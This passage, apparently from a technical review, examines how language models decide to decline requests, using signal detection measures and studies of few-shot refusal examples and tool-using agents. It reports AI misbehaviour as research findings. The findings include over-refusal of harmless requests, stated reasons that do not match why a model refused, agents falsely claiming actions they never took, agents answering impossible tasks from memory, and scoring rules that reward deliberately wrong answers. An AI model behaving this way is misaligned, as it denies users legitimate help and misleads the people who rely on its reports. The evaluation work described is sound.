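A model's stated reason is correct if it identifies a real obstacle, and faithful if it reflects what led the model to decline. The same distinction matters in American credit law, which requires lenders to state their principal reasons for denying credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that a lender could otherwise give an innocuous reason when it had acted on a protected characteristic. The innocuous reason might be true and still not be why the lender denied credit.

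A user may need only a correct reason, because it tells them why the model can't fulfil the request. A developer also needs to know whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it is why the model actually refused, because the actual reason affects how the model handles other requests. If the calendar assistant refuses an email request because it contains the word "send", but says it has no email tool, the reason it gives is correct. However, it will also refuse the harmless question about sending the slides.

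Kim and Kim showed that single words can have this effect. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests, adding the stock refusal to a response only if the request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% when no response had the stock refusal. When the chosen word was different, the model answered 88% to 90% of these questions. In another test, a model trained on stock refusals with explanations declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its stated reason, that it could not help with anything potentially harmful, is incorrect, and the phrase "blow up" is a more likely cause of the refusal.

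*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports a similar problem with questions that a robot can answer in some scenes but not in others. Fine-tuned models gave the same reply to a question whatever the scene showed. Simple classifiers that read only the question did just as well at predicting when to abstain. If a fine-tuned model said it could not see the object, the statement might be true, but the scene would not have caused the refusal.

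Suresh and colleagues found signs of the same gap in models they had not fine-tuned. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed the type of response in 21% to 32% of cases. These changes included switching between answering and refusing, and giving a different reason. The image and the question stayed the same, so a lack of evidence cannot fully explain the models' responses.

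Like Lavi and colleagues, the researchers also caused refusals directly by pushing each model's hidden states in a chosen direction, in this case towards its hidden states for questions it had refused. Depending on the model and prompt, refusals rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, and 43% to 82% of the new refusals cited a lack of evidence in the image. A random push of equal strength did not reliably increase refusals. Missing evidence was the right kind of reason, because the images lacked the information needed to answer, but the models had answered the same questions before the push. The experiment cannot rule out that the push made the models more sensitive to missing evidence, which would make the reason partly faithful.

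*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites wider research showing that the concepts in a model's explanation can differ from those that change its output. It also notes that most tests of faithfulness instead measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Putting the explanation before the label, as in the calendar prompt, allows the explanation to influence the decision but does not guarantee that it will.

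Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the fact given as the reason. If the calendar assistant declines to say when Friday's budget review ends because there isn't one, the developer can add a review to Friday and ask again. The assistant should then give the time. If it still declines, the missing review was not the only cause. The developer can also restore the original calendar and change something that should not matter, such as the day or the wording of the request. The assistant should still decline. Passing both tests would show that the stated reason affects the decision, though other cues might affect it too.

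## Does the model become better calibrated or only more cautious?

Including examples of unanswerable requests in a prompt can produce more correct refusals in two ways. The model may get better at telling them from answerable requests, or it may start to decline when it has less doubt. A developer may be able to get the extra caution without examples by telling the model to decline when in doubt.

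### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates better calibration from greater caution. Suppose a model gives every request a doubt score and declines when the score passes a threshold. Scores for answerable requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for unanswerable requests follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of 1. The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 requests, 200 of them unanswerable.

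| | Correct refusals | False refusals | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 1 apart, threshold 1.5 | 31% (62) | 7% (53) | 0.76 | 39 |
| Means 1 apart, threshold 0.5 | 69% (138) | 31% (247) | 0.76 | 47 |
| Means 2 apart, threshold 1.5 | 69% (138) | 7% (53) | 0.92 | 71 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 more than doubles the correct refusals but more than quadruples the false ones. AUROC stays at 0.76 because it depends only on how the scores rank the requests, and the ranking is unchanged. Moving the mean scores of the two groups of requests further apart gives the same number of correct refusals with no extra false ones. Recall is the same after either change, so it can't distinguish them. F1 can also mislead, since it rises from 39 to 47 when only the threshold moves.

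The lower threshold prevents 76 wrong answers but adds 194 false refusals. The extra caution is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false refusal.

The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). Researchers can estimate it from two rates:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of unanswerable requests that the model declines, and *F* is the share of answerable requests that it declines. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and *d*′ is z(*H*) − z(*F*). If *H* is 0.69 and *F* is 0.31, their positions are about 0.5 and −0.5, so *d*′ is about 1. The matching AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ converts positions back into shares. The formulas assume both curves are normal and equally wide, so the results are approximate.

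Applying the first formula to experiments from earlier sections gives mixed results:

| Experiment, without → with the unanswerable example | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions, average of 13 models | 83% → 86% | 11% → 14% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| Abstain-Test, Qwen2.5 3B | 9% → 59% | 19% → 23% | −0.5 → 1.0 |
| Abstain-Test, Qwen2.5 32B | 57% → 66% | 12% → 15% | 1.4 → 1.4 |

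The radiology result again looks like only a change of threshold, and so does almost all of the nine-point gain that Liang and colleagues found for the 32B model. Only the 3B model clearly became better at choosing what to decline, and it started with a *d*′ below zero.

### Instructions mostly move the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the same method to study instructions. They gave 13 models harmful and harmless requests under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The vaguest prompts only named a priority, such as safety, while the clearest also included a rule for doubtful cases, such as refusing by default.

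Discrimination depended mainly on the model. The type of prompt changed it only slightly, with average *d*′ ranging from 2.25 to 2.46, but changed the threshold much more. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritise answering. Clearer prompts lowered the threshold further but did not significantly change *d*′. For a model with average values, going from the vaguest prompts to the clearest would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 80%, and of harmless ones from about 5% to 6%.

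The study concerns requests that a model should not fulfil, rather than ones it cannot, and it tested instructions, not examples. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each answered only about 30 requests per prompt. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Manipulations meant to bias models' judgements mainly shifted the threshold, while *d*′ changed by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The share of unanswerable examples in a prompt may have a similar effect.

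Whether changing the threshold helps depends on where the model starts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that decided whether a request called for a tool. Both scored about 65%, averaged over requests that needed a tool and requests that didn't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it for most requests, including many that didn't need it, so a prompt that encouraged caution would help one model and harm the other.

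The researchers then trained four other models to act more often. AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its starting value, so the training had changed little except the threshold. Accuracy rose by up to six points on tests where a model had acted too rarely. On tests where a model had acted too often, accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell by up to four points, but in one case it fell by ten.

A changed threshold can also make a newer model look less able to recognise its limits. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares two generations of DeepSeek models on tasks that they should either carry out or decline. The newer model was more inclined to act, but its *d*′ was almost the same, at 1.32 compared with 1.27 for the older model. These figures imply that the newer model declined about 46% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 56%, although it was no worse at recognising them.

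### Learning from its own successes and failures

A developer's examples show a model what the developer believes it cannot do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models could instead learn their limits from their own results. They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, each for a Python programming task. The model earned $1 if its code was correct and lost $1 if it was not.

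For each contract, the model first estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, then received a pass or fail result and its total earnings so far. All of this stayed in the prompt, so by the ninth contract the prompt contained up to eight examples of the model's own successes and failures. A declined contract was less informative because the prompt didn't show whether the model would have succeeded.

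The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They ran each model once on each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a series of nine, so the odds of success were even at every step, whatever had come before. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

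By the fifth contract, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept about half the time, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, and its stated chance of success fell somewhat but stayed too high. GPT-4.1, from 2025, barely changed how many contracts it accepted or how confident it was. Its profit stayed near zero, although its AUROC improved slightly.

GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, earned much more with experience, mainly because they declined more contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and it fell in several smaller models. Every model remained overconfident, with an average stated chance of success above 50% even on the ninth contract. The best learners therefore became somewhat better calibrated and much more cautious, but hardly any better at telling which tasks they could do.

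The worked example shows how caution alone can raise profits. With the means 1 apart and a threshold of 1.5, a model accepts 93% of solvable contracts and 69% of unsolvable ones, and earns about 12 cents per contract. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces these acceptance rates to 69% and 31%, and raises earnings to 19 cents per contract. The model then accepts half of all contracts, as Sonnet 3.5 did, but its AUROC is unchanged.

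This caution was profitable because half the contracts were solvable. If 90% were solvable, the same change in threshold would cut earnings from about 77 cents to 59, while accepting everything would earn 80. Most assistants receive mainly requests they can fulfil, so caution learned from a prompt full of failures could do them more harm than good.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of experience. The instructions told models that failing a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be "more judicious" in future. Some models may have been following this advice more than learning from their results. Barkan and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its confidence. The results may therefore not hold for models that reason first.

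A model's stated confidence that it will succeed does seem to guide its decisions. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions mostly followed a consistent cut-off in stated confidence. The decisions were also risk-averse, so a modest drop in confidence led the models to decline many more contracts.

### When every example is a refusal

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave models prompts whose only examples were harmful requests, up to 20 of them, each followed by a short refusal. They then gave the model an ordinary task, such as listing files or checking a bank balance. The table shows how often models refused these ordinary tasks.

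| Model | No examples | 5 refusals | 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

False refusals rose in all seven models, though by very different amounts. Model size does not explain the differences, since Llama-3.3-70B was affected almost as badly as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary tasks had nothing to do with safety, so they should have been easy to recognise as harmless. The models would probably have refused harmless requests more often if these had resembled the refused ones, just as GPT-3 rejected sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in Sabeti's prompt.

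These figures do not prove that the models only became more cautious. On the researchers' main safety test, Llama-3.1-8B went from handling about 6% of harmful requests safely to at least 90%, a far larger increase than in its false refusals. But the benefit was unreliable. On another test, the same kind of prompt cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's safety rate from 63% to 22%, even though this model had hardly any false refusals.

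The examples were also of requests that a model should refuse, rather than ones it cannot fulfil. Refusals of impossible requests may spread less to other requests, because they don't involve treating the user as suspect, but no comparable measurement shows whether they do. Davis's GPT-3 prompt, which had one answered example and two unanswered ones, did lead the model to reply "I don't know" to some easy questions. Fine-tuning on refusals can also make a model too cautious.

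Adding answerable examples should reduce false refusals. They show the model that it should not always decline, so they should raise its refusal threshold again. If each is matched with a similar unanswerable example, they may also show the model which detail makes a request unanswerable, and so help it tell the two kinds apart. This better discrimination would remove false refusals while keeping the correct ones, whereas a higher threshold alone would reduce both.

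No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether such examples make a model better calibrated or only more cautious. Sun and colleagues compared prompts containing only refusals with prompts containing only completed tasks. On two tests of tool use, the refusals lowered average scores by 4.3 and 2.4 points, while the completed tasks left them almost unchanged. They report no results for prompts that mixed the two. Liang and colleagues' pilot study found that one unanswerable example worked best alongside four answerable ones, but the answerable and unanswerable examples were not matched pairs.

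A direct test would compare three prompts that share the same refusals: one with the refusals alone, one that adds unrelated answered requests, and one that adds an answerable counterpart to each refusal. If the third prompt produced a higher AUROC than the second, the likely reason would be the contrast between each refusal and its counterpart.

### Stating what an abstention is worth

A prompt can state how much each outcome is worth instead of showing a model when to decline. I-CALM, a method from Zong and colleagues, uses no examples. Its prompt says that the model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and earns 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 70%. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making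 no assumptions without evidence.

With a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, GPT-5 mini abstained on 53% of the questions about little-known facts that it would have got right and 88% of those it would have got wrong. With I-CALM, these rates fell to 19% and 64%. The model's ability to tell the two groups apart, measured by *d*′, rose only from about 1.1 to 1.2, so I-CALM had mainly moved an overcautious threshold for abstaining to a more useful level.

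The researchers then tried extreme payoffs in a version without the principles. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates.

| Points for right, wrong and abstaining | Abstained when wrong | Abstained when right | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 48.1% | 10.0% | 1.2 |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 40.0% | 5.8% | 1.3 |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 47.4% | 9.4% | 1.3 |
| +1, −1, +40 | 77.6% | 32.3% | 1.2 |

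The reward for abstaining affected almost nothing but the threshold. Multiplying it by 100 made GPT-5 mini abstain far more, both when it would have been wrong and when it would have been right, but did not change *d*′. However, the model was not calculating its best strategy. With 40 points for abstaining, it should never have answered. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when more than 99% sure, but its behaviour hardly changed.

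Zong and colleagues judge abstention by the difference between the two rates in the table. This measure penalises a model that abstains on everything, but it still depends on the threshold. The difference rises from 38 points in the first row to 45 in the last, although discrimination does not improve.

Comparing methods that answer the same number of questions avoids this problem. The researchers ranked each model's answers by its stated confidence and kept the most confident ones, as many as I-CALM had answered. This cut-off did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini. I-CALM did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and much better for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. Llama withheld 20% of its right answers with I-CALM, compared with 36% with the cut-off, and also withheld more of its wrong ones. The full prompt can therefore improve how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones,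 though not in every model.

Asking for confidence seems to account for part of the benefit. Without that request, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and its *d*′ fell to about 1.0.

### Examples that show confidence

Examples can also show a model how to express doubt about an answer it does give. In an early attempt, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) gave GPT-3 about 50 questions with answers. The researchers added a phrase such as "I think" to an answer when GPT-3 had given the correct answer a probability below 50%, so the phrases reflected the model's own uncertainty rather than a person's guess about it.

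GPT-3 learned to hedge only slightly better than chance. On 100 new trivia questions, it was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it did not. When the examples instead marked confident answers with a phrase such as "I'm sure", GPT-3 was right about 80% of the time with or without the phrase, so users could not rely on it to judge an answer. Putting the phrase before the answer cut accuracy to 63%, compared with 80% when it came after.

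Newer models state their confidence as a number, but examples still do not reliably improve their calibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three open models with and without three examples of stated confidence. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and actual performance, so lower is better. The examples slightly improved all three models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but slightly worsened them on the trivia set TriviaQA, where Qwen3-8B's score went from 0.246 to 0.272. A probe trained on that model's hidden states scored 0.116 on TriviaQA, so the states apparently held information about its chances of answering correctly that the examples did not lead it to report.

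Three examples can show a model what a confidence statement looks like, but they give it little information about whether its own confidence tends to be too high. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supplied that information through a game in which each model answered questions, stated its confidence and received a score. A summary of how over- or underconfident the model had been was then added to the prompt for new questions. Across four models and three benchmarks, this cut the average calibration error by 58% without retraining.

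Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, can fall even if discrimination does not improve. For instance, if a summary led a model to lower every confidence figure by the same amount, its AUROC would not change.

### How to measure an honest gain

When a developer compares a prompt with and without its examples, the model should reply to each request and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be able to fulfil the request. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each confidence level can serve as a threshold, so a single run shows how correct and false refusals would trade off at every threshold. The area under the resulting curve is the AUROC, and calculating it this way does not require the ratings to be normally distributed.

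The developer can then check whether changing the cut-off would have worked as well as adding the examples. If the new prompt declines 14% of answerable requests, the developer lowers the old prompt's cut-off until it also declines 14%, then compares how many unanswerable requests each prompt declines. In the radiology test, the original prompt's *d*′ implies that it would have declined about 87% of unanswerable questions at that cut-off. The prompt with the unanswerable example declined 86%. On these averages, lowering the cut-off would have worked at least as well as adding the example.

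It also helps to have the model attempt every request it declines, as Zong and colleagues did, since some requests labelled unanswerable may turn out to be within its ability. For the calendar assistant, the attempts should run on a copy of the calendar so that they have no real consequences.

Small test sets can mislead. With 100 requests of each kind, an AUROC of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so an apparent rise to 0.80 could be chance. Using the same requests for both prompts makes the comparison more precise. The developer should choose the cut-off on one set of requests and measure the result on another that has a realistic share of unanswerable ones. Choosing a cut-off may require few labelled examples. Dong and colleagues used 50 per benchmark to choose how far and in which direction to shift a model's threshold, and this avoided nearly all the harm that a fixed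 shift towards acting had done.

Calibration should be measured alongside accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that some scoring rules used in training reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. Suppose a model is trained on the Brier score alone and has a 50% chance of being right. If it answers honestly, its lowest average penalty is 0.25, which it gets by stating 50% confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states almost zero confidence, it receives almost no penalty.

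Adding one point for each correct answer removes this incentive. A model that tries its best and honestly states its chance of success, *p*, then scores *p*<sup>2</sup> on average, while a deliberate error scores at most zero. Prompting does not train a model to exploit a score, but a developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the lowest Brier score could still choose one that makes the model less accurate. Choosing prompts by a score that combines correctness and confidence guards against this.

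## Does the method work for agents that act with tools?

Most of the experiments so far have asked models questions, where a mistake results in wrong text. An agent is a model that repeatedly writes a command for a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Whether it can fulfil a request depends on its tools, its permissions and when it is running.

An agent may start a task before discovering that it cannot finish. For example, a calendar tool might accept a command to cancel a meeting, then return an error because someone else organised the meeting. An agent can also report an action that it never took. A user who reads "Done, I've cancelled your dentist's appointment" has little reason to check, and may find out only when the dentist charges for a missed visit.

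Declining is only one sensible response. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a benchmark in which a model should sometimes call a tool, sometimes ask a follow-up question and sometimes admit that it cannot answer with its tools. Leading tool-using models had considerable room for improvement on this benchmark. The paper describes attempts to improve models through training but reports no test of examples in the prompt.

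### Direct tests of examples

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models controlling virtual smart homes, with and without four examples in the prompt. The prompt described every device in the home and what it could do. The model had to write the correct command for each operation, or an error label if the home could not carry it out, for example because the device did not exist. The table gives the share of requests that selected models handled entirely correctly.

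| Model | Possible, one device, without → with examples | Impossible, one device, without → with examples | Impossible, several devices, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2% → 47% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% → 79% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41% → 77% | 14% → 69% | 0% → 3% |
| GPT-4o | 47% → 74% | 79% → 87% | 0% → 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% → 76% | 84% → 84% | 0% → 66% |
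| o3-mini | 28% → 84% | 45% → 88% | 0% → 64% |

The models also did better on possible requests, so the examples did more than make them reject requests. But some of the gain must come from learning the format, because Mistral learned to write valid commands from the examples yet still flagged almost no impossible requests.

Format probably also explains much of GPT-4o's rise from 0% to 62%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, notes that the scoring counts repeated errors, so a model has to write the error label once for each impossible operation. These requests contained 2.3 operations on average. A model that spotted every impossible request but wrote the label only once would have a success rate of 0% and an F1 of about 61. Without examples, GPT-4o's F1 was 55, so it had probably noticed most of the problems already. Requests for one device are a better test of recognition,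 and on those GPT-4o gained eight points and DeepSeek-R1 almost nothing. Requests that mixed possible and impossible operations remained hard even with examples, and the best model, o3-mini, handled only 38% of them correctly.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, separated recognising impossible requests from writing commands. They showed ten models a conversation and a list of tools, and asked whether the tools could fulfil the request, yes or no. To make a request impossible, they either replaced the right tool with a similar one that would not do the job or deleted a necessary detail from what the user said. Their four examples were two possible and two impossible cases. The table shows four models' accuracy when the impossible cases had a replaced tool.

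| Model | API-Bank, without → with examples | ToolBench, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 68.9% → 65.7% | 68.6% → 58.6% |
| GPT-4 | 87.9% → 85.7% | 72.3% → 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 83.4% | 76.5% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1% → 82.5% | 72.6% → 80.6% |

Across all ten models and both sets of tools, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 comparisons and fell in eight. The same balanced examples had opposite effects on different models. On ToolBench, which uses more complicated real-world tools, GPT-4's scores imply that it recognised missing tools about 25 percentage points more often but wrongly rejected possible requests about 12 points more often. Claude 3 Haiku went from recognising nearly half of the missing tools to about a sixth.

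A yes-or-no question can also overstate how well a model notices missing tools while working. GPT-4's accuracy on missing tools was 88% when Yang and colleagues asked it directly, but 80.5% when they let it continue the API-Bank conversations without examples and checked whether it called a tool.

### Carrying on without the necessary tool

The 2026 studies cover newer models, but they test instructions or other remedies, not few-shot examples. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 carry out the tasks, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. This produced 1,036 tasks that were meant to be impossible. Two people checked 283 of these and confirmed that 95% were. In most of the others, a remaining tool could do the same job,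 such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

The study gave the models no examples, but instructed each one to judge first whether its tools were sufficient and, if they were not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The table shows how often five of the nine models carried on anyway, averaged over the four benchmarks, and how many tokens they used on impossible tasks.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Impossible tasks continued | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it carried on |
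|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 24% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 24% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 45% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 55% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 74% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most reliably when a task was impossible, but they also completed the fewest original tasks. Some of those failures may be false refusals, because the success rate does not distinguish them from ordinary mistakes. The longer, multi-turn tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines and shops, were the hardest to recognise as impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99% of them.

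Cheng and colleagues read 100 cases in which a model had continued with a task, and in 91 it had given a final answer without calling any required tool. They suspect that models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. The paper counts every continued task as correctly completed, so its totals do not show how many answers were right.

Splitting the work between two models made them much less likely to carry on with impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 58% of them when working alone. When it only planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B executed the plan, the pair carried on with 2.6%. The researchers suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs, which exposes a missing one before any action. However, they tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, so they did not measure false refusals.

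Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Their customer-service agents, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5, were supposed to pass unsupported requests to a human but did so only about 20% of the time without help. Yet a separate copy of Sonnet 3.7, given a list of known problem types and asked to check the conversation, flagged nearly every faulty turn the researchers had planted. Inserting its conclusion into the agent's reasoning worked better than adding recovery instructions to the system prompt.

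The calendar prompt has the assistant make a comparable check by stating what each request needs before choosing a label. These results suggest that this may work better than giving only a label, though neither study tested it in a few-shot prompt.

### Promises and false reports

A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" cannot keep that promise if it runs only when the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested such promises with 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory of past conversations. One of its five setups had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass cases to human staff.

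A response failed if it promised something impossible, promised something possible without calling the necessary tool, or claimed an action that had not happened. With no tools, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed 46% of the time, and 9% of all their responses falsely claimed an action. The automatic grader was somewhat too strict, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% after allowing for its false alarms. With a scheduler, the models failed 15% of the time.

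GPT-6.1 Sol did much better. It failed 4.4% of the time when it had no tools. In 5,860 responses across all the setups, it never falsely claimed to have taken an action, although it graded those responses itself. It mostly declined or asked a question before acting.

The researchers tried three remedies on the smaller models, none of which used examples. The first added a paragraph of facts, for example that the assistant ran only when the user sent a message. The second added a card of instructions to call the right tool immediately or say plainly that it could not help. The third used a checker to flag faulty replies, which the model then rewrote. The table shows changes in percentage points.

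| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Possible requests declined with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The assistant could fulfil none of these requests without tools, so extra caution could not make it decline one wrongly. When it had a scheduler, the instructions made the models decline reminders that they could have set. The models showed the same trade-off without the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B failed 50% of the time with no tools but declined fewer than 1% of the requests it could fulfil with a scheduler. For Qwen3.5 9B, the figures were 35% and 15%.

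If a few-shot prompt shows an assistant declining to set reminders, it should also show the assistant calling the tool to set one and confirming the reminder only after the tool reports success.

Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSmartHome*, check both what an agent says and what it does. Their benchmark contains 1,632 spoken requests to a smart home, of which 476 are infeasible. Some refer to devices that do not exist. Others give contradictory times, or ask for something beyond a device's physical limits. If a user asks for more speed from a fan that is already at its maximum, the agent passes only if it meets four conditions:

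- It clearly declines.
- It gives the labelled reason, in this case that the fan cannot go any faster.
- It does not claim to have changed or scheduled anything towards the request.
- Its factual claims agree with what its tools reported.

These conditions catch agents that decline for the wrong reason and agents that say "I did it, but...". The best of the 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved the goal in 73% of all episodes, compared with 82% for people. That score covers both feasible and infeasible requests. Many errors came from misjudging which device the user meant, for example by misreading a pointing gesture. The study did not test examples of refusals or instructions to refuse.

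### Limits that appear only after trying

Sometimes an agent can discover a limit only by trying something and seeing the result. In another test, Yang and colleagues showed models the outcome of a tool call that lacked a necessary detail. When the tool returned an error, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each recognised the problem 96% of the time. When the call went through without an error, GPT-4o still recognised the problem 79% of the time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 7% of the time.

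No tool reports an error when a model is out of its depth on a puzzle. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, used Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One puzzle asks for 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. A solution exists:

(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 151

The request is therefore possible, but a particular model may be unable to fulfil it, and it can hardly know this before trying.

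The researchers tested five models on puzzles with three to eight numbers, with and without an instruction to give up on puzzles they could not solve. The models almost never gave up without the instruction. When it was added, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 declined some puzzles, but gpt-oss-120b did not. On the hardest puzzles, more than 80% of futile attempts continued despite the instruction. This part of the study tested instructions but not examples.

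As puzzles became harder, Qwen3-32B got worse at distinguishing the ones it could solve from the ones it couldn't. The researchers counted a puzzle as solvable if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts. The share of unsolvable puzzles that it declined fell from 100% to about 30%, while the share of solvable ones that it declined rose from 0% to 10%. A badly set threshold alone would not explain this, because changing the threshold would move both rates in the same direction.

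Most failures were plausible solutions with a hidden error. In one, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that an expression equalled 0.3 when it equalled 0.6. An agent might similarly report that a failed action had succeeded. Qwen3-32B also used two to three times as many tokens on futile attempts as on refusals.

Labelling a request before the work begins is of little use for such limits. An example would need to show an attempt, a check of the result and an honest decision to stop. It is uncertain whether such examples would help models distinguish tasks they can complete from tasks they can't, since the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment mostly became more cautious after seeing their own failures.

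### Examples that survive a change of tools

Examples can become wrong when an agent's tools change. The calendar prompt includes the line "I have no tool for sending email", which becomes false once the developer adds one. The assistant might then keep declining to send email because the example shows it doing so. If the developer removes a tool, an example of a successful action that used it could lead the assistant to claim it can still perform that action.

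Examples can point to a tool list instead of stating a permanent limit. The HomeBench prompt in *CoEvo-RSI* includes a warning that its four examples show the format in other households and that commands must fit the current home. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) includes a prompt instructing the model to check what each tool covers. If the tools provide population data only for Denmark, none of them is suitable for a question about Sweden's population.

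The calendar examples could follow the same approach, with a separate tool list in each:

| Tools in the example | Request | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar | Email Priya the time of the budget review. | This needs a tool that sends email, and the list has none. | Offer a draft. |
| Read calendar; send email to colleagues | Email Priya the time of the budget review. | This needs a tool that sends email to a colleague, and the list has one. | Send the email, then confirm once the tool reports success. |
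| Read calendar; send email to colleagues | Email my dentist to ask for a later time. | The email tool reaches only colleagues, and the dentist is not one. | Offer a draft for the user to send. |

The first two examples have the same request but different tool lists, so the model cannot predict the label from the request alone and has to use the list. The third example shows that a tool's name is not enough to determine whether the request can be fulfilled.

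The instructions should also say when the model may use its own knowledge in place of a tool. A model can name the capital of France without a search tool, but it needs a tool to send an email or check today's calendar. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks whether knowledge, tools or both would be enough. The prompt in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* warns against refusing too often when no tool fits, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their agents never to answer from memory in that situation.

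Pointing to the tool list does not guarantee success. The cases in Yang and colleagues' test came with their own tool lists, and examples still lowered accuracy in eight of 20 comparisons. A developer can check the rule, like any stated reason, by changing the fact it depends on, which here is whether the list includes the needed tool. The assistant should send the email when the list includes the email tool and decline when it does not, whether or not the list also includes a calculator.

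## When is fine-tuning worth its cost instead?

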